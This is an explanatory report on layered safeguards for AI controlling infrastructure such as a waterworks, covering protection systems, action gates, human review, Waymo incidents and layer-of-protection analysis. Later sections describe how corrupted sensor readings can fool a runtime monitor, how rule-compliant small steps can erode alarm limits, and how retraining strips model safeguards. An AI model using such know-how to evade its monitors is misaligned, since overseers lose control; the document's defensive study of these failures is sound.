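A filter can calculate the right inflow and still fail if the valve sticks open. A protection system avoids this by having its own sensor, logic and means of acting. At the tank, a float switch at 4.9 metres could cut the power to a second valve on the inlet pipe. A spring closes this valve when the power goes off, so a broken wire also shuts it. If it closes within ten seconds and the level is rising by 9 millimetres a second, the water rises no higher than 4.99 metres. The valve then stays shut until staff have found the cause and reset it.

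The float switch does not need to predict anything or process the AI's request, so engineers can examine the whole system in an afternoon. In *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum recommend avoiding complexity wherever possible, and cite Canadian rules that separate the safety systems of nuclear plants from their control systems. Access rights have to be separated too, because an AI that can change the trip level or reset the valve could undo the protection.

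A protection system may sit idle for years, and a jammed float looks the same as a working one until the water rises. If hidden faults occur at a rate of λ a year and staff test the system every *T* years, the average chance that it will fail when needed is about λ*T*/2. With one hidden fault every 50 years and a yearly test, this is 1%. Monthly testing lowers it to less than 0.1%, if the tests cover the float and the valve as well as the electronics.

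The protection system also needs a safe state to go to, which isn't always obvious. Cutting power to the chlorine pump protects people from too much chlorine but makes a shortage worse. When chlorine is low, the system has to close the plant's outlet instead, which leaves the town dependent on stored water.

### The gate for language-model agents

An agent that can change settings across a network or plant may propose thousands of different actions, so a single limit or float switch isn't enough. Bilal and colleagues use a program outside the model to check each proposed action before it is executed. The program receives the action, the evidence the agent has collected, the operator's policies and a list of invariants, which are properties that must always hold. It then allows or denies the action, and the agent can't bypass it.

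If the gate works correctly, every change it allows satisfies the policies and invariants in its model, but it guarantees nothing about what the model leaves out. Suppose an agent at the waterworks proposes a new firewall setting, and the gate confirms that the control room can still reach every pump. If the network map omits a radio link that engineers added last month, the change could still cut off the pump on that link. Bilal and colleagues also mention failures caused by outdated evidence, defects in the checking program and equipment that doesn't carry out the command. Repeating the check immediately before execution helps with outdated evidence but not with a wrong map.

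The gate also needs hard limits on time and the number of attempts. Otherwise, an agent can keep making and abandoning plans forever without breaking a rule. When the agent reaches a limit, it should stop and pass the problem to a person.

The survey found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and help with diagnosis, but much less for agents that change configurations or run a process by themselves. It proposes a step-by-step procedure for a gate but does not test it. An operator can adopt the structure, but its use elsewhere is not evidence that a particular agent is safe.

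### Gradual rollout and reversal

Some faults will get past all these checks, so the operator can start a change in one place and extend it only if nothing goes wrong. Engineers call the first place a canary. If the waterworks has four identical treatment lines and installs a new version of the dosing model on one of them, a bad dose from that version affects only about a quarter of the water.

The length of the trial determines what it can find. If the new version gets one dose in 1,000 wrong, independently each time, a one-day trial of 288 doses has a 25% chance of including an error, and a week-long trial has an 87% chance. Neither trial would show much about how the new version handles storms if the weather stays dry. A week is also too short to reveal damage that takes months to appear.

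The operator should choose the conditions for reversing a change before the trial starts, such as residual chlorine below a fixed level for two readings. Otherwise, staff under pressure to finish may explain away a bad result. Reversal also has to work when the change has broken the connection. A network device can keep a copy of its old settings and restore them after ten minutes unless an engineer confirms the new ones. Mobile operators adjust such checks to the risk of the change.

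### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2018, Google let an AI directly control the cooling in several of its data centres. An earlier version had only made recommendations. The system ran every five minutes, like the invented dosing model. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described the safeguards that August in *Safety-first AI for Autonomous Data Centre Cooling and Industrial Control*. Software checked each action against the operators' constraints before sending it, and the local control system checked it again on arrival. The system discarded actions if its predictions about them were too uncertain. Staff could end AI control at any time and return to the ordinary control rules.

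DeepMind reported energy savings that rose from about 12% to about 30% over nine months. It had deliberately kept the AI within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by researchers from Google and DeepMind, reports savings of about 9% and 13% in live trials at two other facilities and lists keeping within constraints among the difficulties. These are the developers' own results, but they show that an AI can be worth using even with limits and a fallback.

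### What the checks cost

Checking takes time, so the plant needs a safety margin to cover the delay. At the storage tank, checking every 20 seconds instead of every 10 would lower the Simplex switching point from 4.64 metres to 4.55. If a simulation of the chlorine dose takes four minutes, the dose that reaches the pump is based on readings at least four minutes old.

A cautious monitor may also reject actions that would have been safe. Miller and colleagues give an extreme example in which a monitor that keeps the plant in its recovery region never lets the AI act, although the AI would have been safe at every step. Real cases are seldom this extreme, but an operator should measure how often the AI is in control before claiming its benefits.

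Each check an operator adds can cause more needless switches to the fallback. If ten checks each wrongly reject one good dose in 10,000, and their false alarms fall at different times, the waterworks will switch to its fallback about 100 times a year. If each switch lasts an hour, the waterworks will be on its fallback only about 1% of the time. A needless trip of a protection system can be more serious. Shutting down a whole waterworks may lower the pressure in the pipes so far that dirty water seeps in, and staff who see too many false trips may disconnect the protection system.

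Suppose each float switch in a tank misses 1% of real emergencies and trips needlessly once every five years. If the plant installs two and lets either close the valve, the pair will miss 0.01% of emergencies, but needless trips will double. If the valve closes only when both switches trip, needless trips will be rare, but the pair will miss nearly 2% of emergencies. Three switches with a majority vote will miss about 0.03% and still cause few needless trips. These figures assume the switches fail independently.

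The hardest errors to stop are harmful actions that break no rule. The dosing model could swing the dose from 1 to 4 milligrams and back every two and a half hours without leaving its range or changing the dose by more than 0.2 milligrams at a time. Zheng and colleagues warn that a series of individually plausible decisions can violate a safety requirement. An agent with permission to adjust an alarm by 2% a day could lower the low-chlorine threshold by 45% in a month. A limit on the total change from an approved value would prevent that, but someone has to anticipate the need for it. Engineers can look for such gaps by checking which commands from past accidents and near misses the rules would allow.

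## Human approval of AI outputs

When an agent reaches its limit and passes the problem to a person, that person becomes the last check. People can notice things that no rule covers, but they tend to trust a machine that is usually right, and they can review only so many cases an hour.

### Three arrangements

A person can approve each action before it happens, veto an action within a time limit, or supervise the system and intervene when something looks wrong. These arrangements differ most when nobody responds, because an action that needs approval does not happen, while under the other two it goes ahead. The EU's legal duty of human oversight leaves the choice of arrangement largely open.

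| Arrangement | If nobody responds | Process it suits | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Nothing changes | One that can wait for the review and any queue | New controller settings; a repair procedure |
| Veto within a time limit | The action goes ahead | One with minutes or hours to spare | Tonight's pumping schedule |
| Supervise and intervene | The AI carries on | One too fast or too frequent for individual review | Routine chlorine doses |

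CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a "human in the loop", which usually means that a person must approve an action before it takes effect. Its reasons include safety and the delay that AI can add to control. But a person adds far more delay than a model, so the advice works best for slow processes.

Reviewing even a fairly slow process can take a lot of staff time. If someone spent three minutes on each of the waterworks' 100,000 doses a year, that would take 5,000 hours, or roughly three full-time jobs. If one dose in 10,000 were wrong, reviewers would see an error about once every five weeks. It makes more sense for staff to supervise routine doses and approve only unusually large changes.

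When reviewers have only a veto, an action goes ahead unless someone objects. If the reviewer is busy with a burst pipe, every action goes ahead, and the log looks the same as if the reviewer had agreed. The system should therefore record whether anyone opened each proposal and use the fallback for important actions that nobody has seen.

Supervision works only if the person has time to notice a problem, understand it and act. In the storage tank example, the AI's request would raise the water to its limit in less than the 30 seconds the valve takes to close, so even a supervisor who reacted instantly would be too late.

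### Do people catch wrong advice?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking other evidence. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine did not report it, or to act on an incorrect report.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it.

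Professional training reduces people's tendency to accept wrong AI suggestions but does not eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%.

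Neither experiment took place in a control room, and operators who know their plant well might do better. But they would also see errors much less often, since only one chlorine dose in 10,000 is wrong. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

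Human review helps in some settings. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. However, where people alone were more accurate than the AI, the two together tended to do better than either alone. Review is therefore most promising where the operator has reason to think staff are more accurate than the model.

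A reviewer can also turn a safe situation into a dangerous one. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, describes such a case in Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The agent answered "No", and the car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The investigators have not yet determined the cause.

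Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the company's system can reject an agent's advice, but the system did not reject it in this case. An operator who lets a person override a cautious output should check that override too. For example, the limit on the chlorine dose should also apply to doses that staff enter by hand.

### How many cases one person can review

A reviewer who needs three minutes per case can handle 20 an hour. If 15 cases arrive in an hour, evenly spaced, the reviewer has 15 minutes to spare.

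Real cases tend to bunch together. If they arrive at random at an average of 15 an hour, the standard formula for a queue with a fixed service time gives an average wait of

*W* = ρ*s* / (2(1 − ρ))

Here *s* is the time per case (3 minutes) and ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy (0.75). The wait is 4.5 minutes, so a decision takes 7.5 minutes on average. That is too slow for a dose due every five minutes, even though the reviewer is idle a quarter of the time.

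If one disturbance produces 60 cases in an hour, a reviewer who handles 20 an hour will still have 40 waiting at the end of that hour. If arrivals then fall straight back to 15 an hour, the queue shrinks by only five an hour and takes eight hours to clear. A second reviewer joining after the first hour would cut this to about an hour and a half.

The daily average would not reveal the problem. One hour with 60 cases and 23 hours with 15 each average about 17 an hour, which is within the reviewer's capacity. There may be no visible backlog either if the reviewer starts approving cases after a glance. The operator should record how long each review takes, since a sudden fall in review time during a disturbance is a warning sign.

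### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in confirmation requests created a backlog.

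Waymo (2026) gave a fuller timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests to agents rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stayed at the intersections because a car waits until an agent answers. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5.55 pm.

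Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or others had to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that some of the stops were due to ordinary traffic or to congestion from the power cut rather than to dark traffic signals.

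*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a March 2026 city hearing, says instead that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That is more cars than Waymo had in the area, so the figure probably counts stops rather than cars. The account's figure of at least 63 retrievals agrees well with the filing.

The accounts differ more on the harm. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the regulator in January of a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed emergency vehicles. The later filing mentions two cars that emergency staff had to move. SFCTA reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services. The cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

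City dispatchers then faced another queue on Waymo's hotline for first responders. They called it 31 times and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

The timeline fits the queue calculation. The same procedure worked for hours, then failed within an hour once requests arrived faster than agents could answer them. The published figures allow only a rough estimate of capacity. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Suppose that staffing was similar in December and each answer took one minute. The 70 agents could then answer 4,200 requests an hour. If all 829 cars were on the road at once and each made five requests an hour, they would leave almost no capacity for other cities.

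Network delay was a minor factor by comparison. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven driverless-vehicle companies, criticises average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds. Such delays can matter when a vehicle is moving, but each recorded stop in San Francisco lasted at least 120 seconds.

A backlog of cars can also grow because stalled cars cause congestion, which causes more stops. Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear the gridlock, agents might have had to free particular cars first rather than treat each car as a separate case.

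Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and can mark a region as blacked out. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, a Waymo manager told the hearing that cars with that information no longer need to contact an agent at each dark light. The company also described a system for prioritizing urgent problems and said it would keep a line open for the city during large events.

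Marking the region upstream eases the downstream bottleneck, because better live input reduces the number of outputs that need approval. This is sensible if agents almost always confirmed that the car could go. If they often said no, it removes a useful check when the streets are most disorderly. Outsiders can't tell which was the case, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often remote staff intervene.

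The fix also applies only to power cuts. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the companies can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could both block roads and cut the mobile network, so the cars would need help more often when their requests were less likely to get through.

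### Making review more reliable

A reviewer who sees only the AI's recommended dose and its reasons has little independent information to check them against. A laboratory sample or a phone call to the river authority would help, but the students in Skitka's experiment had accurate gauges and still followed the automated aid. Having reviewers write down their own answer before they see the AI's may work better. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and similar designs on 199 people and found that they reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than simple explanations did, though participants liked them less. CISA recommends that AI outputs come with clear explanations, which can help a reviewer find a mistake but are not independent evidence.

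**Fewer and better-chosen cases.** Control rooms already have too much to review. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* describes floods of 1,000 alarms an hour. A prototype assistant from his US government laboratory groups the alarms and asks the operator to approve or reject proposals, such as recalculating the power flows or changing the output of power stations. Recalculating the power flows changes nothing on the grid and could probably run without approval, which would leave the operator more time to review changes to power station output.

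Breast cancer screening in Sweden provides good evidence for selecting which cases get more human review. In a trial of 80,033 women, reported by Lång and colleagues in 2023, an AI sent one group's high-risk X-rays to two radiologists and most of the others to one. Radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in this group, compared with 5.1 in the group where every woman's X-rays received the usual two readings, and the reading workload was 44% lower.

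If the AI selects which cases people review, they may never see the errors it makes with confidence. Waymo's remote agents, for example, respond to requests and do not watch the cars continuously. An operator should select cases by how much harm an action could do as well as by the AI's uncertainty, and add a small random sample.

**Planted test errors.** In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. Planted errors also measure reviewers' performance. Three a week would give the waterworks about 150 tests a year, compared with ten real errors. If the staff caught 120, the operator would know they catch about 80% of errors of that kind. The software must discard a planted dose whatever the reviewer answers, so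 that a missed one can't reach the pump.

A reviewer who no longer practises working without the AI may lose the skill needed to judge its outputs. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined this risk at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

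Operators should practise diagnosing problems as well as handling the controls. When Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014, the pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. At a waterworks where an AI recommends chemical doses, staff could choose the doses themselves for one shift a month while the AI's recommendations are only logged. Comparing the two sets of doses would also show where the staff still know better than the AI.

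**A default when nobody answers.** Several companies told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that a car that cannot reach its remote staff in time will usually pull off the road, which assumes that it can do so without help. Waiting at a dark traffic signal is a cautious default for one car, but hundreds of cars waiting together can block a city's streets. Operators should therefore test a default with every request unanswered at once. The waterworks could hold the last approved dose for 15 minutes and then switch to its fixed dose.

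### Where approval is worth having

The best argument for human approval is that people know things the system cannot measure. For example, an employee who signed for a delivery of stronger chlorine knows why the usual pump setting is now wrong, even though all the model's readings look normal. People can also recognise that a situation is new and stop to find out more.

Accountability is one argument for human approval, because a named reviewer has a reason to take care and can explain the decision later. The argument is weaker when the reviewer has 20 seconds per case and sees only the AI's own account of it, since they then have no real control over the result. Holding that person responsible mainly protects the supplier and the managers who designed the process.

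Human approval is likely to fail when the operator needs it most, which is the main reason not to rely on it. An unusual event can make the AI less reliable, fill the review queue and take staff away to other emergencies. Approval is therefore best reserved for a small number of consequential actions that can wait, with automatic limits as a backup. The operator can test whether those limits are sufficient with two simulator exercises. In one, the reviewers approve everything for an hour, and in the other they don't respond to any requests. If either behavior would endanger the public in real operation, the plant needs another automatic check.

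## Comparing and combining the two placements

An operator with money for one more safeguard has to decide where on the path to put it. The table compares the options on six points. Checks on live inputs have their own column because in most practical respects they resemble downstream checks.

| | Training data and model | Live inputs | Outputs and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes removed | Bad records, poisoned data, a faulty version of the model | Broken sensors, old or unfamiliar readings | None; the check stops the error but not its cause |
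| Errors visible | Faults in the data; wrong answers in the situations tested | Readings that are impossible or contradict one another | Outputs that break a limit or contradict a reference |
| Delay in service | None | Usually slight | Slight for a limit, minutes for a simulation or a person |
| Cost per decision | Falls with every decision the model makes | Low, apart from false alarms | Low for a limit, high for a person |
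| Dependence on the supplier | High | Low, unless the model runs on the supplier's computers | Low, unless the supplier has locked the controller |
| After a model update | Staff must repeat the checks | Sensor checks carry over; a detector of unfamiliar inputs needs a new threshold | Limits carry over; thresholds based on the old model's behaviour do not |

The cost per decision depends more on the type of check than on its position. If cleaning the waterworks' training data costs $50,000, that comes to ten cents a dose over five years and 500,000 doses. A coded limit on the dose costs almost nothing to run, while three minutes of staff time at $40 an hour costs $2.

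Model updates are a reason to favour downstream checks. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* notes that safety engineers have traditionally scrutinised the decision to put a system into service more than later updates, but that general-purpose models change much faster. If the dosing model's supplier delivers a new version every month, someone has to repeat the upstream tests 12 times a year. The ceiling on the pump setting stays valid with each new version because it depends on what people can safely drink, not on how the model works.

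### The argument for upstream effort

Some wrong outputs look like right ones. A dose of 1.2 milligrams per litre is within the permitted range even when the water needs 2, and a pollution detector that misses a spill produces no alarm to check. Months of normal outputs don't rule out a backdoor either.

Upstream repairs also last. If a flow meter's records are in the wrong units, correcting them once improves every later dose. Otherwise, a downstream check has to catch the same mistake each time. If the mistake affects 1,000 doses a year and the check catches 95% of them, 50 still get through.

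O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give experimental evidence in *Deep Ignorance* that an upstream safeguard can outlast later ones. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove biology that might help someone make a weapon. In the two-stage version of the filter, a program searched each document for suspicious terms and passed any with at least two to a small classifier. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

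They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after training to scramble the model's internal processing of a topic. Both worked about equally well at first. They then tried to teach the models the missing biology. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text), more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Even harmless training on Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking but not filtering. An operator who trains a supplier's language model further on the plant's own manuals might therefore remove a safeguard by accident.

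However, filtering did not stop a model from using the dangerous information when the prompt included a passage containing it, whereas circuit breaking did. Models with both safeguards did best overall, but none resisted an attacker who retrained the model and also supplied the passage.

These results apply to infrastructure only in part:

- The study did not compare upstream with downstream safeguards. Circuit breaking changes the model before it enters service, so by position it is upstream too.
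- Filtering removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that it appears insufficient to suppress harmful tendencies, such as producing toxic text.
- The dosing model has the opposite problem. It is more likely to fail because its training data lacked storms than because it knows too much.
- The waterworks' language model assistant reads manuals while in service. Filtering its training data would not stop it from repeating a dangerous instruction on a page it retrieves.

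The main weakness of the upstream argument is that staff can repair only the causes they have found. Whether an operator can recognise an error at the output also depends on what they can compare the output with. A second chlorine sensor can show that a dose of 1.2 was too low, but only after the water has been dosed. The upstream argument is much stronger when no such comparison is available in time, as with tomorrow's electricity demand.

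### The argument for downstream effort

Testing can't show that a model is safe in every condition it will meet, and the river may change after the tests. A ceiling on the pump setting prevents a severe overdose whether the error comes from poisoned data, a broken sensor or a fault nobody predicted.

Grosvenor and colleagues argue that the final check on a model's output must use a reference outside the model. A model's confidence score may be high in conditions that are new to the model, and the score has all the model's blind spots. It can help staff decide which outputs to examine, but it can't replace a limit or a measurement.

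An output check that shares a faulty sensor with the model will approve the wrong dose. A downstream check also cannot make a bad model useful. If one dose in ten were wrong and the check caught nearly all the wrong doses, the waterworks would switch to its fallback about 10,000 times a year. The public might be safe, but the operator would be better off without the AI.

The argument for downstream safeguards is stronger for errors large enough to break a fixed limit, since one simple check can catch errors with many different causes. For errors that stay within the limits, the argument for upstream safeguards is stronger. Most plants will face both kinds of error, so the operator needs to know how much protection the two placements give together.

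### Ten dangerous doses a year

Suppose that without any checks, 1 in 10,000 of the waterworks' 100,000 doses a year would be dangerous, or ten a year. Upstream checks prevent 80% of these, which leaves two. A downstream check catches 95% of the errors that reach it. If the two placements fail independently, 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 dangerous doses a year get through, or one every ten years.

Now suppose half of the surviving errors come from a chlorine sensor that the downstream check also reads. The check misses all of these (one a year) and 5% of the other half (0.05 a year). The total is 1.05 a year, more than ten times the earlier figure, although the check still catches 95% of the errors that don't involve the sensor.

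In general, the number of dangerous doses that remain each year is

*R* = *N*(1 − *u*)(*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*))

Here *N* is the number of dangerous doses without checks, *u* is the share that upstream checks prevent, *s* is the share of survivors that come from a fault the downstream check shares, and *d* is the share of the other survivors that it catches. The formula shows the effect of different improvements:

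| Arrangement | Dangerous doses a year |
|---|---|
| No checks | 10 |
| Upstream checks only | 2 |
| Both, with a shared sensor | 1.05 |
| The same, but the downstream check catches 99% of the other errors | 1.01 |
| The same as the third row, but upstream checks prevent 90% | 0.53 |
| Both, with an independent sensor for the downstream check | 0.1 |

Making the downstream check more sensitive hardly helps, because most of the errors it misses come from the shared sensor. Better upstream checks halve the risk, while an independent sensor cuts it by about 90%. Even if only 5% of the surviving errors came from the shared sensor, the total would be 0.195, nearly twice the figure for independent checks.

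The result of 0.53 depends on the better upstream checks catching sensor errors and other errors equally well. If the additional error they prevent each year is the sensor error, only 0.05 dangerous doses remain, compared with about 1.0 if it is the other error. An operator therefore needs to know which errors an upstream improvement will prevent, as well as how many.

All these catch rates are invented. An operator could estimate real ones by planting errors, but would have to include faults in the shared sensor. A test that plants wrong doses while every sensor works would score the downstream check at 95% and miss the problem caused by the shared sensor.

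### Common causes and independent layers

A common cause failure is one fault that defeats two or more safeguards at once. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* gives the examples of a flood and a loss of cooling. It uses the term *common mode failure* when systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design.

A sensor is only one of the things that upstream and downstream checks can share:

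- **Missing experience.** If engineers use the same storm-free records to train the model and to set the limits on its doses, a severe storm may expose errors in both.
- **Software.** If one program converts units for both the model and the output check, a mistake in it can make a wrong dose look right. Grosvenor and colleagues cite operating experience with digital controls in the nuclear industry, where faults common to every identical copy of a program are the dominant common-cause concern.
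- **People.** An engineer who has the wrong strength for the chlorine solution may use it both to clean the training data and to set the pump's ceiling.
- **Updates.** A supplier that updates the model and its output check together can break both in one night.

Engineers can look for faults that disable several checks at once by introducing one fault at a time into a copy of the system and counting how many checks still respond. If a false sensor reading stops every check from responding, the plant effectively has only one safeguard against that fault.

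The chemical industry has a standard method for judging combined safeguards, called *layer-of-protection analysis* (LOPA). It has grown in popularity since a book on the subject was published in 2001, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Overview of Conditional Modifiers*. The analyst estimates how often something will go wrong, how likely each layer is to fail and how bad the result would be. Multiplying the frequency by the failure probabilities gives an estimate of how often the harm will occur.

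The multiplication is valid only for independent layers, so layers that are not independent earn no credit. AIChE's *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* requires that a layer can stop the harm without being impaired by the event that started it or by any other layer. The layer must also meet other conditions, including regular maintenance and audits, secure access and proper management of changes. The change management condition would apply whenever someone retrains the model or adjusts a check.

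At the waterworks, an analyst would probably count better training data as reducing dangerous doses from ten to two a year, rather than as a layer of protection, because it acts before anything goes wrong. If the event is a sensor fault, the analyst would give no credit to the downstream check that reads the same sensor. Suppose the plant adds a protection system that has its own chlorine sensor and fails 1% of the time. If the analyst gave credit only to this system, they would expect 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 dangerous doses a year, or one in 50 years.

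That estimate is cautious, since the downstream check still catches errors that do not involve the sensor. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo‐independent protection layers in risk analysis* (2015) notes that, in general, assuming independence may be too optimistic, while giving a partly dependent layer no credit is pessimistic. In the example, before the plant adds the protection system, the optimistic estimate is 0.1 dangerous doses a year, the pessimistic estimate is 2, and the true figure is 1.05. Without good data on the shared faults, the pessimistic estimate is the safer basis for a decision.

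People are hard to count as layers of protection. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 2016) warns in a set of slides that it is difficult to show that operators and their tasks are independent, and gives the example of an operator who relies on the control system's own sensor. A reviewer at the waterworks who sees only the model's readings would have the same problem. HSE also considers LOPA poorly suited to complex systems, where failures may depend significantly on one another.

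LOPA requires judgement even for a simple hazard such as an overfilled tank. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* looked for good practice and weaknesses in how operators of fuel storage sites had applied it. LOPA is harder to apply to an AI system because the frequency of errors may change with every version of the model.

### When the monitor's measurements are corrupted

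In runtime assurance, a trusted monitor can switch control from the AI to a fallback. The monitor depends on its readings, just as the safety filter on the storage tank depends on its level sensor. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) works out how many sources of readings an attacker can corrupt before the monitor becomes unreliable.

If the attacker controls *q* sources, the monitor must be able to determine the quantity that defines safety even after losing any 2*q* sources. The number doubles because the attacker can make the readings fit two explanations. Suppose four sensors measure the chlorine in one pipe and an attacker controls two. If two sensors read 0.8 milligrams per litre and two read 0.2, the monitor can't determine which pair is correct. With a fifth sensor that the attacker doesn't control, it can identify the correct reading because three sensors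 agree.

Real plants also use equations that connect different measurements, so counting sensors isn't enough. An attacker can choose false values that satisfy these equations, like the errors the residual test can't detect. The condition describes the worst case. Accidental faults are less likely to satisfy the equations, although a shared calibration error can.

When the condition is not met, the operator has to trade safety against availability. A monitor that selects a single explanation may pick the harmless one and leave the AI in control. A monitor that switches to the fallback whenever any possible explanation is dangerous is safe, but it lets the attacker force the plant onto its fallback at will.

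Al-Eryani simulated the attack on a simplified mobile network with six cells. The monitor that accepted the harmless explanation never switched, and the load deviation reached 53 times the safe limit. The cautious monitor kept the deviation to 58% of the limit. An ordinary monitor that found the best fit to all the readings also switched in time, at 77% of the limit, so the attack does not defeat every monitor in practice.

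Protecting a few measurements made a large difference. With three counters the attacker couldn't influence, the monitor could tolerate two corrupted sources if they might be anywhere. When it was known that only the six sources outside those counters could be false, the monitor could tolerate all six. With only two protected counters, it could tolerate just one. An operator might therefore gain more by protecting a few well-chosen sensors than by adding many ordinary ones. The best positions depend on the system. In the six-cell network, two adjacent protected counters worked better than two far apart.

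Al-Eryani's main theorem assumes measurements without random noise, and the simulated attacker knew the system exactly. When the attacker's model of the network was off by 1%, the false readings became detectable in 92% of trials. The paper has a single author, and most of its figures come from the simplified six-cell network. Monitors in many other systems probably also need some readings that an attacker can't reach, but the paper's exact numbers don't apply widely.

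The study also tested a monitor that judged five AI agents by how well their messages agreed. Each agent drew the right conclusion from its readings, but some of those readings were false. The agents' messages still agreed enough for the monitor to keep rating them as trustworthy while the network left its safe range.

### Voting among AI reviewers

This is also a danger when several AI models vote on whether an action is safe. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, propose a voting system for agents that manage cloud computing services. An agent submits a change with its evidence to a panel of two, four or seven AI reviewers. Riskier changes go to larger panels and need stronger approval. A separate program makes the change only if the vote meets the rules, and a reviewer with a critical role, such as security, can veto it.

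Because reviewers may make the same mistakes, He and Yu first measure how often each pair fails on the same cases. The system then selects a panel with different models and roles, and excludes pairs whose errors are too closely correlated for the level of risk.

They tested the system on invented changes to cloud services, such as deleting old backups or opening a firewall:

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
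|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent reviews its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Diverse panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

A panel of copies was no better than one agent checking itself. But the copies all used a small, fast model, while the diverse panel could include larger ones, so diversity may not explain the whole difference between the panels. In a separate simulation, He and Yu varied the correlation between reviewers' errors. The diverse panel approved 0.1% of unsafe changes when errors were independent, 0.8% when the correlation was 0.5 and 8.4% when it was complete.

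The median delay was 1.45 seconds for low-risk changes and 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones. A high-risk review also used about 83,000 tokens, ten times as many as a low-risk one. The delay would be acceptable at the waterworks, but rejecting 3.1% of safe doses would trigger the fallback about 3,100 times a year. A panel would be better suited to reviewing, say, 200 configuration changes a year, about six of which it would wrongly reject.

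He and Yu generated the scenarios from templates, decided themselves which answers were correct and did not test safety-critical physical infrastructure. They also say that operators must measure the error rates and correlations again when the models, prompts or conditions change. The reviewers in their system all receive information collected by the control system. Using different models reduces shared errors in reasoning, but the models could still agree on the wrong answer if a stuck sensor supplied that information at the waterworks. Operators would need an independent measurement to deal with that error.

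### What false alarms do to the calculation

In the waterworks calculation, two dangerous doses a year reach the downstream check, which catches 1.9 of them. If the check also rejects 1% of good doses, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a year, so only about one alarm in 530 is real. Reviewing each alarm for three minutes would take a manageable 50 hours a year, but staff would see a real error only about once every six months and might stop looking carefully.

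Better upstream checks make each downstream alarm less likely to be real, because fewer dangerous doses reach the downstream check. Without them, ten dangerous doses a year would reach it, and about one alarm in 106 would be real. The operator should still improve the upstream checks.

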